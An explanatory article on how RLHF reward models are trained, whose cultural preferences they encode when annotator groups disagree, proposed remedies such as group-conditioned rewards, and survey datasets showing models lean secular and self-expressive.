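# Whose Cultural Preferences Reward Models Encode, and Whether They Can Be Steered Toward a Target Culture

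## What a reward model is and how "culture" is measured in this research

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and rates how good the response is, usually with a number. People cannot rate every response an AI assistant produces during training, so developers use a reward model trained to predict human ratings. This is part of a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is still one of the methods companies use to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

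Many questions people ask an AI assistant have no answer that everyone would prefer. Whether an ageing father should move into a care home, or how bluntly to decline an invitation, depends a good deal on the place and community one lives in. Yet a typical reward model gives each response a single score, and the assistant learns from that score. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whose preferences the scores reflect, and whether developers can get a reward model to judge responses as people in a chosen country or community would.

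### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

To collect the data, developers have a language model write two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. A prompt with one chosen and one rejected response is a preference pair. The annotator can be a person or another AI model. Lambert puts the price of a human preference at a dollar or more and that of an AI preference at under a cent, which largely explains the appeal of AI annotators. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. For cultural questions,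 bias is a greater concern than noise because a biased AI annotator will repeat its bias across the whole dataset. Human labels can also be biased, depending on who the annotators are.

The reward model turns these choices into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then

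P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, often written σ, of the difference between the two rewards. If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted preference for A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so as to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

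loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

| Reward of chosen minus reward of rejected | Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss is large when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order and almost zero when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also gives each response a single reward regardless of who is judging, which becomes a problem when groups of annotators disagree. Lambert notes that most teams keep only the direction of a preference and discard its strength before training.

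Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model (the base model). They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number, then train the whole model on preference pairs. The reward model therefore starts out with whatever the base model learned from its training text.

Developers use a trained reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the assistant under training (the policy model) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In best-of-N sampling, the weights don't change. The policy model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement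 learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses the same way can still produce somewhat different assistants.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reward model's grasp of culture carries over to the assistant trained with it. The team built a benchmark, CARB, in which a reward model has to pick the one culturally fitting response out of four, and then used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy model. Reward models with higher CARB scores produced policy models that did better on separate multilingual tests of cultural competence. CARB accuracy accounted for more than 60% of the variance in those results, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated into many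 languages. Seventeen reward models is not a large sample, and another language model, GPT-4o, graded two of the three tests. But the link is strong enough to take seriously, and it appeared again when the team used 20 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses (best-of-N).

The design described so far, which gives each response one number, is called a classifier reward model, or a "discriminative" one in some of the literature, including *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025). The alternative is a generative reward model, or LLM judge, which is a language model that receives judging instructions, the prompt, and the candidate responses, then writes a verdict, often after giving reasons or listing criteria. It needs no special output layer, so any capable chat model can serve, although some teams train one specifically for judging. According to Lambert's book, generative judges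 score below classifiers on reward-model benchmarks. On CARB, however, seven of the ten best scorers were generative, and the best classifier came fifth. The difference also matters for steering because, although both kinds accept extra text describing a user or a country, a judge that writes out its criteria gives researchers something to read and train on when it gets a culture wrong.

### What stands in for culture

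*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers on language models and culture and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers defined it implicitly through the datasets they chose. The review sorts what they measured into demographic proxies, meaning the group whose culture is at issue, and semantic proxies, meaning the part of life under study, such as food, kinship or values. In a study of festivals in Indonesia, for example, Indonesia is the demographic proxy and festivals are the semantic proxy. Region served as the demographic proxy in 37 of the 90 papers, language in 35, and the two together in 17.

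Country of residence is the most convenient label because surveys and annotation companies already record it, but it leaves out differences between people within a country. To estimate how much it misses, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial language models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement with the models as 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and characteristics together explained substantially more than either did alone. The study tested assistants rather than reward models, and nearly all the respondents were European, but it suggests that a country label captures something real that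 education and income do not account for, and misses about as much again. Social scientists have long disagreed about this. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz (2011), who held that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), who defended the nation as a powerful cultural unit.

Using language to represent culture takes even less work, since a researcher only has to translate the prompts. But Spanish, Arabic and English are each spoken in many countries. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of assistants' values, had to assign a nationality to each language it tested, and it assumed American for English. Translation also changes the wording of questions but not the choice of what to ask. For the values part of CARB, Zhang and colleagues took questions written in English for an international survey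 and had GPT-4o translate them into the other languages.

Survey answers come closer to what people say they value, and the main source is the World Values Survey, an international research programme founded by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. It has run in waves since 1981 in over 120 countries, which hold almost 90% of the world's population according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. The eighth wave began in January 2024. Interviewers ask representative national samples about 250 questions face to face.

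Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a map with two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) describes traditional societies as stressing religion, deference to authority and ties between parents and children, and as rejecting divorce, abortion and euthanasia; secular-rational societies lean the other way on all of these. The second axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy and trust first. Each axis is based on five questions, and the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists their wording. One question for the traditional axis asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 ("not at all important") to 10 ("very important"). One for the survival axis asks whether most people can be trusted or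 whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people.

Answers to the God question show a large and plausible difference between two countries, but also how a national average can mislead. In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), 15.7% of the 2017 American sample chose "not at all important", compared with 0.3% of the 2021 Venezuelan sample. But the American answers cluster at the two ends of the scale, with about 39% at 10. They average 6.7, though only one respondent in nine answered 6 or 7. A reward model fitted to the average American answer on this question would therefore match very few Americans.

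The map has other limits. Its two axes account for 70–75% of the variance between countries, according to *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that takes its user profiles from the survey. That figure leaves out differences between people within a country. The boundaries drawn on the map are approximate because people place them by hand. The map's makers don't treat it as neutral, either. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes societies moving toward the secular, self-expressive corner as they grow richer and better educated, and calls this an "emancipatory moral progression". Wightman and colleagues add two warnings about the underlying data. They cite Alemán and Woods (2016), who found that the survey's value scales do not measure the same thing everywhere and that meaningful comparison is safe mainly among rich post-industrial democracies.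 They also warn that language models have very probably read the questions and published results during training, so a model that reproduces Venezuelan answers may simply have memorised them.

The remaining stand-in for culture is written norms, which are statements about how people in a place behave or expect others to behave. For CARB, Zhang and colleagues drew on the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on customs by country, and had GPT-4o turn its assertions into questions. These norms deal with greetings, gifts and mourning, which value surveys barely cover. They also present a custom as settled when some of the people concerned may ignore or resent it. Adilazuarda and colleagues borrow anthropology's distinction between thin description, which records from outside that people of a certain group do a certain thing, and thick description, which includes their own account of why. Nearly everything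 a reward model can learn from a list of norms is thin, as are most survey answers. Adilazuarda and colleagues also point out that the categories largely follow Western debates about diversity, so caste, for instance, seldom appears.

### Knowing a culture, favouring it, and judging by it on request

A finding that a reward model "does well" on a culture can mean quite different things. In the earlier example of the ageing father, a user asks what to do, response A explains how to choose a good care home, and response B suggests ways for him to live with the family.

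Cultural knowledge is the ability to tell which response most people in a given country would expect. A reward model can have this ability and still score a different response higher.

The default lean is the kind of answer the model scores higher when it has no information about the user. If A scores 1 point more than B, the model predicts that people would choose A 73% of the time, and an assistant trained on such scores will drift toward recommending care homes to everyone.

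A reward model is steerable if specifying whose values to apply, in the prompt or through further training, can change which response it scores higher. Suppose a note that the user puts family duty first cuts response A's lead from 1 point to 0.5. The predicted preference for A falls from 73% to 62%, which is a shift in the right direction, but best-of-N would still select A every time. A study that reports only average shifts in reward can therefore make steering look more successful than a user would find it.

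*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measures a reward model's default lean with survey questions. The reward model scores every possible answer to a question, and a standard formula converts the scores into percentages, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three answers become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. The paper then compares these figures with the percentage of real respondents in each social group who chose each answer. It tests steering in a separate experiment, in which the prompt also describes a target group. Ghate and colleagues likewise run their benchmark once without a user profile, to measure the default lean, and again with one, to measure steering.

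CARB is harder to classify as a test of values or of knowledge. Models given reference material on the right culture wrote its correct responses, and models given deliberately mismatched material wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model can score well by recognising facts. Zhang and colleagues do test values separately from commonsense knowledge. Of the four areas they tested, reward models found values the hardest and performed least consistently on them across cultures, so competence in one area evidently does not guarantee competence in the other.

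The default lean and steerability are the easiest pair to confuse, because a lean can look like successful steering. A reward model that favours secular answers will agree with respondents in a secular country even without instructions, so high accuracy there is no evidence that it can follow them. The informative test uses a target culture whose values conflict with the model's default, and compares scores with and without the instruction.

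## What a single reward score does when groups disagree

Suppose a user writes that their mother has died and asks how to cope. Annotators compare two replies, one offering secular comfort and one about prayer and the afterlife. Group A makes up 70% of the annotators and chooses the secular reply 90% of the time. Group B makes up the other 30% and chooses it 20% of the time. The dataset records each choice but not the annotator's group.

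Across the whole pool, the secular reply wins 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.69 / 0.31), or about 0.80, in its favour. A reward model trained only on group A would learn a gap of 2.20, and one trained only on group B would learn −1.39. The pooled score understates group A's preference and reverses group B's. The pooled score would be the same if there were no groups and every annotator had a 69% chance of choosing the secular reply. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this to the method's assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting choices are noisy readings of one shared truth.

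They note that many developers also reduce the labels to a majority vote before training, which makes matters worse for B. With five annotators per pair drawn from this pool, the secular reply would win the majority vote about 82% of the time, and the fitted gap would nearly double, to 1.54.

### What group B receives

The next step turns the score into behaviour. If reinforcement learning reaches its theoretical optimum, the trained policy follows a simple formula:

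π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y))

Here π_base is the policy before training, r is the reward, and k sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. A weak penalty for moving away from the original model means a large k. Suppose the original model writes each kind of reply half the time. The pooled gap of 0.80 then gives these results:

| k | Secular replies served | Chance that an A user gets the reply they would choose | Same chance for a B user |
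| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% | 39% |
| 3 | 92% | 83% | 25% |
| 5 | 98% | 89% | 21% |

Training leaves group B worse off than no training, while group A ends up within about a point of its best possible result. Best-of-16 sampling is even worse for group B, because a user sees the religious reply only if all 16 drafts are religious, which happens once in 65,536 tries.

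*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and proposes a different penalty that makes the policy reproduce the reward model's percentages. In the example, everyone would then get the secular reply 69% of the time. Group B would get the reply it prefers more often than before, but still less often than the secular one.

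### Pooled training works like a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context, here the annotator's group. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

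When the training loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its opponents, must equal the response's actual average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

With only two replies, a Borda count is just a majority vote. It starts to behave differently when there is a third. Add an "open" reply, which offers comfort and asks whether faith is important to the user, and suppose the annotators choose as follows:

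| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secular over religious | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Secular over open | 65% | 20% | 51.5% |
| Open over religious | 83% | 50% | 73.1% |

The secular reply beats each of the others head to head, but the open reply gets the highest reward because its average win rate is slightly higher, at 60.8% compared with 60.3%. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability over depth of support. This preference may be welcome in a culturally divided pool, since it pulls the assistant toward answers that few people mind. The usual complaint is that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

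The outcome also depends on which alternatives are in the data. If religious replies make up less than about 27% of the candidates, the secular reply overtakes the open one, even though no annotator has changed their mind. Language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the mix of candidates can easily be an accident of sampling. Halpern and colleagues report a fix that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone still has to decide when two responses count as similar.

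Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, another known weakness of Borda counts. If A's annotators said they preferred the open reply to the religious one 81% of the time instead of 83%, their favourite would rank first.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can give any response any score. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, and they can lose even the basic guarantee that a response ranks above another when every annotator prefers it to the other. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen when the reward model is linear in fixed features.

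### How far average welfare can fall

A comparison shows which reply someone prefers but not how much they care. If A's members instead chose the secular reply only 75% of the time and B's members chose it 1% of the time, it would still win 52.8% of the pooled comparisons. But if each group's own reward gap measures how strongly its members feel, the average gap is 0.7 × 1.10 + 0.3 × (−4.60) = −0.61, and the religious reply would do more good overall.

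Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off customers to stop mentioning a grant for low-income students. They show that pooled training ranks responses by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Cultural disagreement is unlikely to meet that condition, because it is concentrated on particular topics. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the right ranking from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many comparisons it has.

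Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can be. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is how reliably choices follow utilities. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users may get as little as half the average utility they could have had.

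If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 for β = 1 and about 2.5 for β = 5. The proof relies on a population that looks indifferent. In an example with β = 5, a fifth of users have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others. The remaining four-fifths have utility 0 for the special response and 0.1 for all the others. The minority nearly always picks the special response and the majority leans only slightly against it, so every comparison comes out close to 50:50 and the special response can't be identified from the data. Yet its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

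Standard RLHF can do much worse than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues showed that when the policy must stay close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy whose responses no rival policy can beat on average, and it achieves the minimum.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares an author with the original paper, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those the starting policy tends to produce. Without the mismatch, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Disagreement alone therefore looks less damaging than the 2025 result suggested, and developers have a reason to be careful with preference data collected on another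 model's responses.

### Why one reward cannot fit both groups

A policy can be the best possible on average and still fail group B. In the original example, the average reward gap is 0.7 × 2.20 + 0.3 × (−1.39) = 1.12 in favour of the secular reply, so a policy that maximises average utility without knowing who is asking will give everyone that reply. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies averaging with its classic defence, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both choose consistently under uncertainty, and society treats people alike and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities, though whether a minority should accept that is a moral question.

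Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, looked at the groups separately. They proved that the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward and those of a group's own reward is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the annotators, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a bound on the size of the features the reward model uses. In the example, ε is the difference between 90% and 20%, or 0.7. The numerator is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for group B and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for group A. These are exactly the distances between the pooled preference of 69% and each group's own, which shows where the result comes from: pooling averages the groups, and the average lies closer to the bigger one. A second theorem carries the gap over to the policy, which has to fall short of what a policy trained for that group alone would achieve.

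Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but the minimum gap shrinks smoothly to zero as the groups become more alike. The proof also assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features, unlimited data, and a group that stands out more than any other. Most importantly, it assumes that the reward model does not take the group as an input. It does not rule out a single neural network that serves both groups by using that input.

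Their experiments show the effect in a trained model. The team used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with conflicting tastes and varied the ratio between them. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the choices of the group that later became the minority 70% of the time. At ten to one, its accuracy for that group fell to 42%, which is worse than chance, while its accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%. The simulated groups had deliberately opposed instructions, so real groups will probably differ less.

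### Formal ways out

The most direct remedy is to give the reward model the user's group as an input. A conditioned reward, r(x, y, c), scores response y to prompt x for a user from group c. Developers can train it with the ordinary loss, as long as every preference pair is labeled with the annotator's group. In the example, it can learn a reward gap of 2.20 for group A and −1.39 for group B. A policy that also receives c can then give each group the reply that most of its members prefer, which A's members would choose 90% of the time and B's members 80% of the time.

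A separate reward model for each group gives the same result here but needs more comparisons. The models share no training data, so a small group has to supply enough comparisons to train its model on everything, including the many things on which it agrees with everyone else.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, proved that conditioning the policy on recorded groups can simultaneously give every group the best possible distortion guarantee, even if the groups overlap. The guarantee needs only one comparison per user, but its error for each group depends on how many users are in that group. If B made up 3% of annotators instead of 30%, the dataset would have to be about ten times as large to serve B equally well.

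They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and expertise. Distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the pooled data. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so pooled training left at least one group worse off than random serving would have. The team chose the groups partly because their tastes appeared to differ in a held-out sample, which somewhat favours the method. Group labels help only to the extent that they predict preferences, and Wightman and colleagues found that a country label predicts some preferences but misses many.

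Other methods do not use group labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread indicates disagreement. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions so that the share of functions preferring each response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. With ten functions, about seven would favour the secular reply and three the religious one. Halpern and colleagues argue that predefined groups are a poor guide because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. However, the same 69% could come from many different populations, and the three functions that favour the religious reply need not correspond to group B. The assistant also still has to find out which function suits the person it is talking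 to.

As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, which trains one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. If the groups are unrecorded, an algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains all their answers, retrains the models, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated annotators, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. However, the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of each group's rewards, so someone has to put the groups on a common scale before the worst-off one can be identified. And if the measure is the chance of getting the reply one would choose, the best a single policy can do for the worst-off group in the example is to give A and B 50% each, which is fair but no better than the untrained model.

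The last option is to choose the voting rule deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, should guide who gives feedback, what kind they give, and how developers combine it. Among the three replies to the grieving user, a Borda count picks the open one, whereas unconstrained Nash learning always picks the secular one because that reply wins every head-to-head vote. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that when there are two options, both rules always choose the more popular one, even if its majority is barely over 50%. Their rule aims to match each response's probability to the share of people who rank it first, which they estimate from anonymous comparisons. The comparisons are usually consistent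 with a range of shares, so the match is approximate.

| Remedy | Must annotators' groups be recorded? | What else it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioned reward r(x, y, c) | Yes | The user's group when the assistant replies |
| Separate reward per group | Yes, unless an algorithm can infer them from each annotator's choices | Enough comparisons from every group, and the user's group |
| Distribution over rewards | No | Several annotators per pair, if the shares are to match |
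| Maximising the worst-off group | Yes, or inferred as above | A common scale for the groups' rewards |
| Explicit voting rule | No | Reliable win rates between responses |

Much of this depends on whether the dataset records which comparisons came from the same annotator, which takes little effort during data collection. According to the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, but two comparisons linked by an anonymous annotator ID are enough under mild conditions. Methods that rely on these links cannot be used on a dataset once the IDs have been dropped.

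The size of the disagreement is an assumption in this calculation. If group B chose the secular reply 60% of the time instead of 20%, the pool would choose it 81% of the time, both groups would rank the two replies in the same order, and one score would serve them about as well as two. Researchers have to ask people in different countries to judge an assistant's answers to find out which case is closer to reality.

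## Who is asked, and what they are given to choose from

A preference dataset can record disagreement between cultures only if people who disagree helped label it and the responses they saw differed in ways they cared about. The best-known early datasets came from a few dozen people.

### From contractors to AI judges

OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022), the forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Applicants took a screening test, and OpenAI favoured those whose rankings of responses agreed with its researchers'. This made the labels more consistent, but people who disagreed with the researchers about what makes a good answer were less likely to be hired.

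Anthropic released its "helpful and harmless" (HH) data in the same year. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, 28 of whom supplied most of the labels. Those 28 therefore averaged more than 3,000 labels each. All the conversations are in English. The published data do not show which annotator supplied which label, so nobody outside Anthropic can check how often the 28 disagreed or about what.

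AI models have since taken over much of this work. In UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, GPT-4 judged responses written by several other language models. The Allen Institute for AI also used GPT-4o as the judge for Tülu 3 (2024), its open recipe for training assistants. For many of the preference pairs in Olmo 3 (2025), the institute marked a large model's response as chosen and a much smaller model's as rejected, without having a judge compare them.

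Human preferences still influence an AI label through the people who trained the judge and the instructions the dataset's makers gave it, but no one can trace the label to a person or a country. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback learns to predict GPT-4's ratings, and collecting more of them would not add new people's preferences. The large-versus-small method involves even less judgement. It teaches a reward model to favour whatever distinguishes a strong model's writing from a weak one's, along with any cultural lean the strong model has.

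### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a description of the person who gave it. In late 2023 the team recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. In the United Kingdom and the United States, the team matched its samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere it ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to keep Prolific's many European workers from dominating the sample.

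Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from an AI model. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people in their community would disagree on. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at each turn. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

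Unlike a simple choice, the slider records how strongly a person prefers a response. But two people who like a response equally may score it 80 and 60, so the scores are safer for comparing responses rated by the same person than for comparing people.

People from different groups brought up somewhat different subjects. After controlling for the type of conversation, Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the associations they tested between groups and subjects were statistically significant, at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. But the subjects overlapped a lot. In one cluster of nearly identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious people all asked whether God exists. People's preferences still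 differed when the prompt and the responses were the same.

The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who was rating. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and poorly in open-ended ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants from the whole pool, about ten models took first place fairly equally often, so a shift of several places in a small regional group is weak evidence that preferences differ by region.

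In their most direct test of sampling, the team examined what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the American sample, had each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that choice suited everyone else. They also drew panels of 100 made up only of men, white participants, or people aged 45 and over. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less, and all-male panels tended to make worse choices for everyone who was not male. White panels' choices suited the American sample as a whole slightly better than those of representative panels, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would prefer the white panels, even though their choices left non-white participants worse off.

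No panel could have chosen a model that most people liked best. In the American sample, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer, compared with 25% for a model picked at random.

How much of this disagreement is about values is harder to say. In the opening survey, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful responses at between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. For responses that reflect their own values the average was 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, went back to the PRISM conversations about values and controversies and had a language model classify the reasons participants gave in their written feedback:

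| Reason given for the preference | Share of feedback |
| --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factuality | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

Participants could give several reasons for a choice. They cited values least often, at 5.7%, when the chosen and rejected responses expressed very similar values, but the share did not keep rising as the responses grew further apart, and it was 10.4% in the quarter of pairs with the largest gap. These figures may be too low, since a person who finds religious advice useful might call it "helpful" without mentioning religion. Even so, a reward model trained on such choices will mostly learn what people consider a well-made answer, and the label alone gives no way to separate any cultural signal from that.

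### The same prompts in five countries

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom judged the same responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used fixed prompts instead. They used the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and the US sample was also representative by race.

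The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", "Who were the Normans?" and one for a funny wedding toast to a groom the user once dated. Each participant saw 20 prompts, with four short responses to each. One response was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For the other three, the team had the same model write candidates that differed in values, then picked one from each end of a value dimension and one "balanced" response. In 70% of the sets, that dimension was one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map (traditional versus secular-rational, or survival versus self-expression). A smaller study with about 200 people per country had suggested that these axes separated people's preferences best. Professional translators put the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and Indian participants could choose between Hindi and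 English.

On the first axis, a secular response counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, and each participant's score was the average over their choices. The second axis worked the same way. In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle but spread widely, with a substantial share of participants in each of the four corners of the map.

The distributions also looked much alike from country to country. Although Inglehart and Welzel derived the two axes from differences between countries, Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that the axes did not explain such differences at all for these prompts. They suspect this is because the World Values Survey covers God, abortion and national pride, whereas their participants were choosing travel tips and productivity advice. If that is right, giving a reward model the user's country would help little on everyday requests,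 and many people in every country would still get an answer they liked less. Country might matter far more on religion or family duty, but this survey had few prompts that could show it.

The spread within countries is real, but the individual scores exaggerate it. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama response, which people chose 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. An American participant saw about 14 prompts that varied on the map's axes, or seven per axis if they were split equally. Without the default choices, about three per axis remain. After three choices, someone who picked at random among the three written responses would land near one end of the scale about 30% of the time. Some of the people who appear strongly traditional or secular may therefore have no firm leaning either way.

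Default choices were dropped because the default response was usually secular or self-expressive, so participants who wanted such an answer often had two to choose from, while those who wanted the opposite had one. With the default included, preferences shifted toward self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular. A sizeable share of people in every country remained on the survival side.

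### Where 21 models stand among those people

The team then gave the same prompts to 21 commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned further toward secular or self-expression values than the balanced response that participants had seen. Its judgments agreed with the team's own labels 80–84% of the time on the traditional–secular axis and 88–91% on the self-expression axis. In English, nearly every model scored as both secular and self-expressive.

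Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that only 41% of people scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest-scoring model on each. The other 59% chose answers that were, on average, more traditional or more survival-minded than any model's.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the figure. A person could choose the balanced response and score 0.5, but the judge almost always had to place a model's answer on one side. An answer only slightly more secular than the balanced response therefore counted as fully secular, which pushes the models' scores toward the extremes. Each person's score also rests on only a few choices, so some people fall below the cut-off by chance. Both effects make the overlap look smaller than it probably is. Many participants also picked the default answer of a model with this same lean, perhaps because it was better written.

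The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese as in English, but less strongly, and in Hindi some of them moved toward traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but in Hindi it stressed that the site is free and accurate and saves time.

The most important consequence for preference data is that annotators usually have no traditional response to choose. Developers usually sample several responses to a prompt independently, from one or more models. On these prompts, only 15% of sets of four responses contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival-minded response. In the other 85% of sets, an annotator who would have preferred a traditional answer could not choose one, and the dataset recorded their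 choice as a preference for one secular answer over another. Recruiting more varied annotators does not fix this, because they would be choosing from the same responses.

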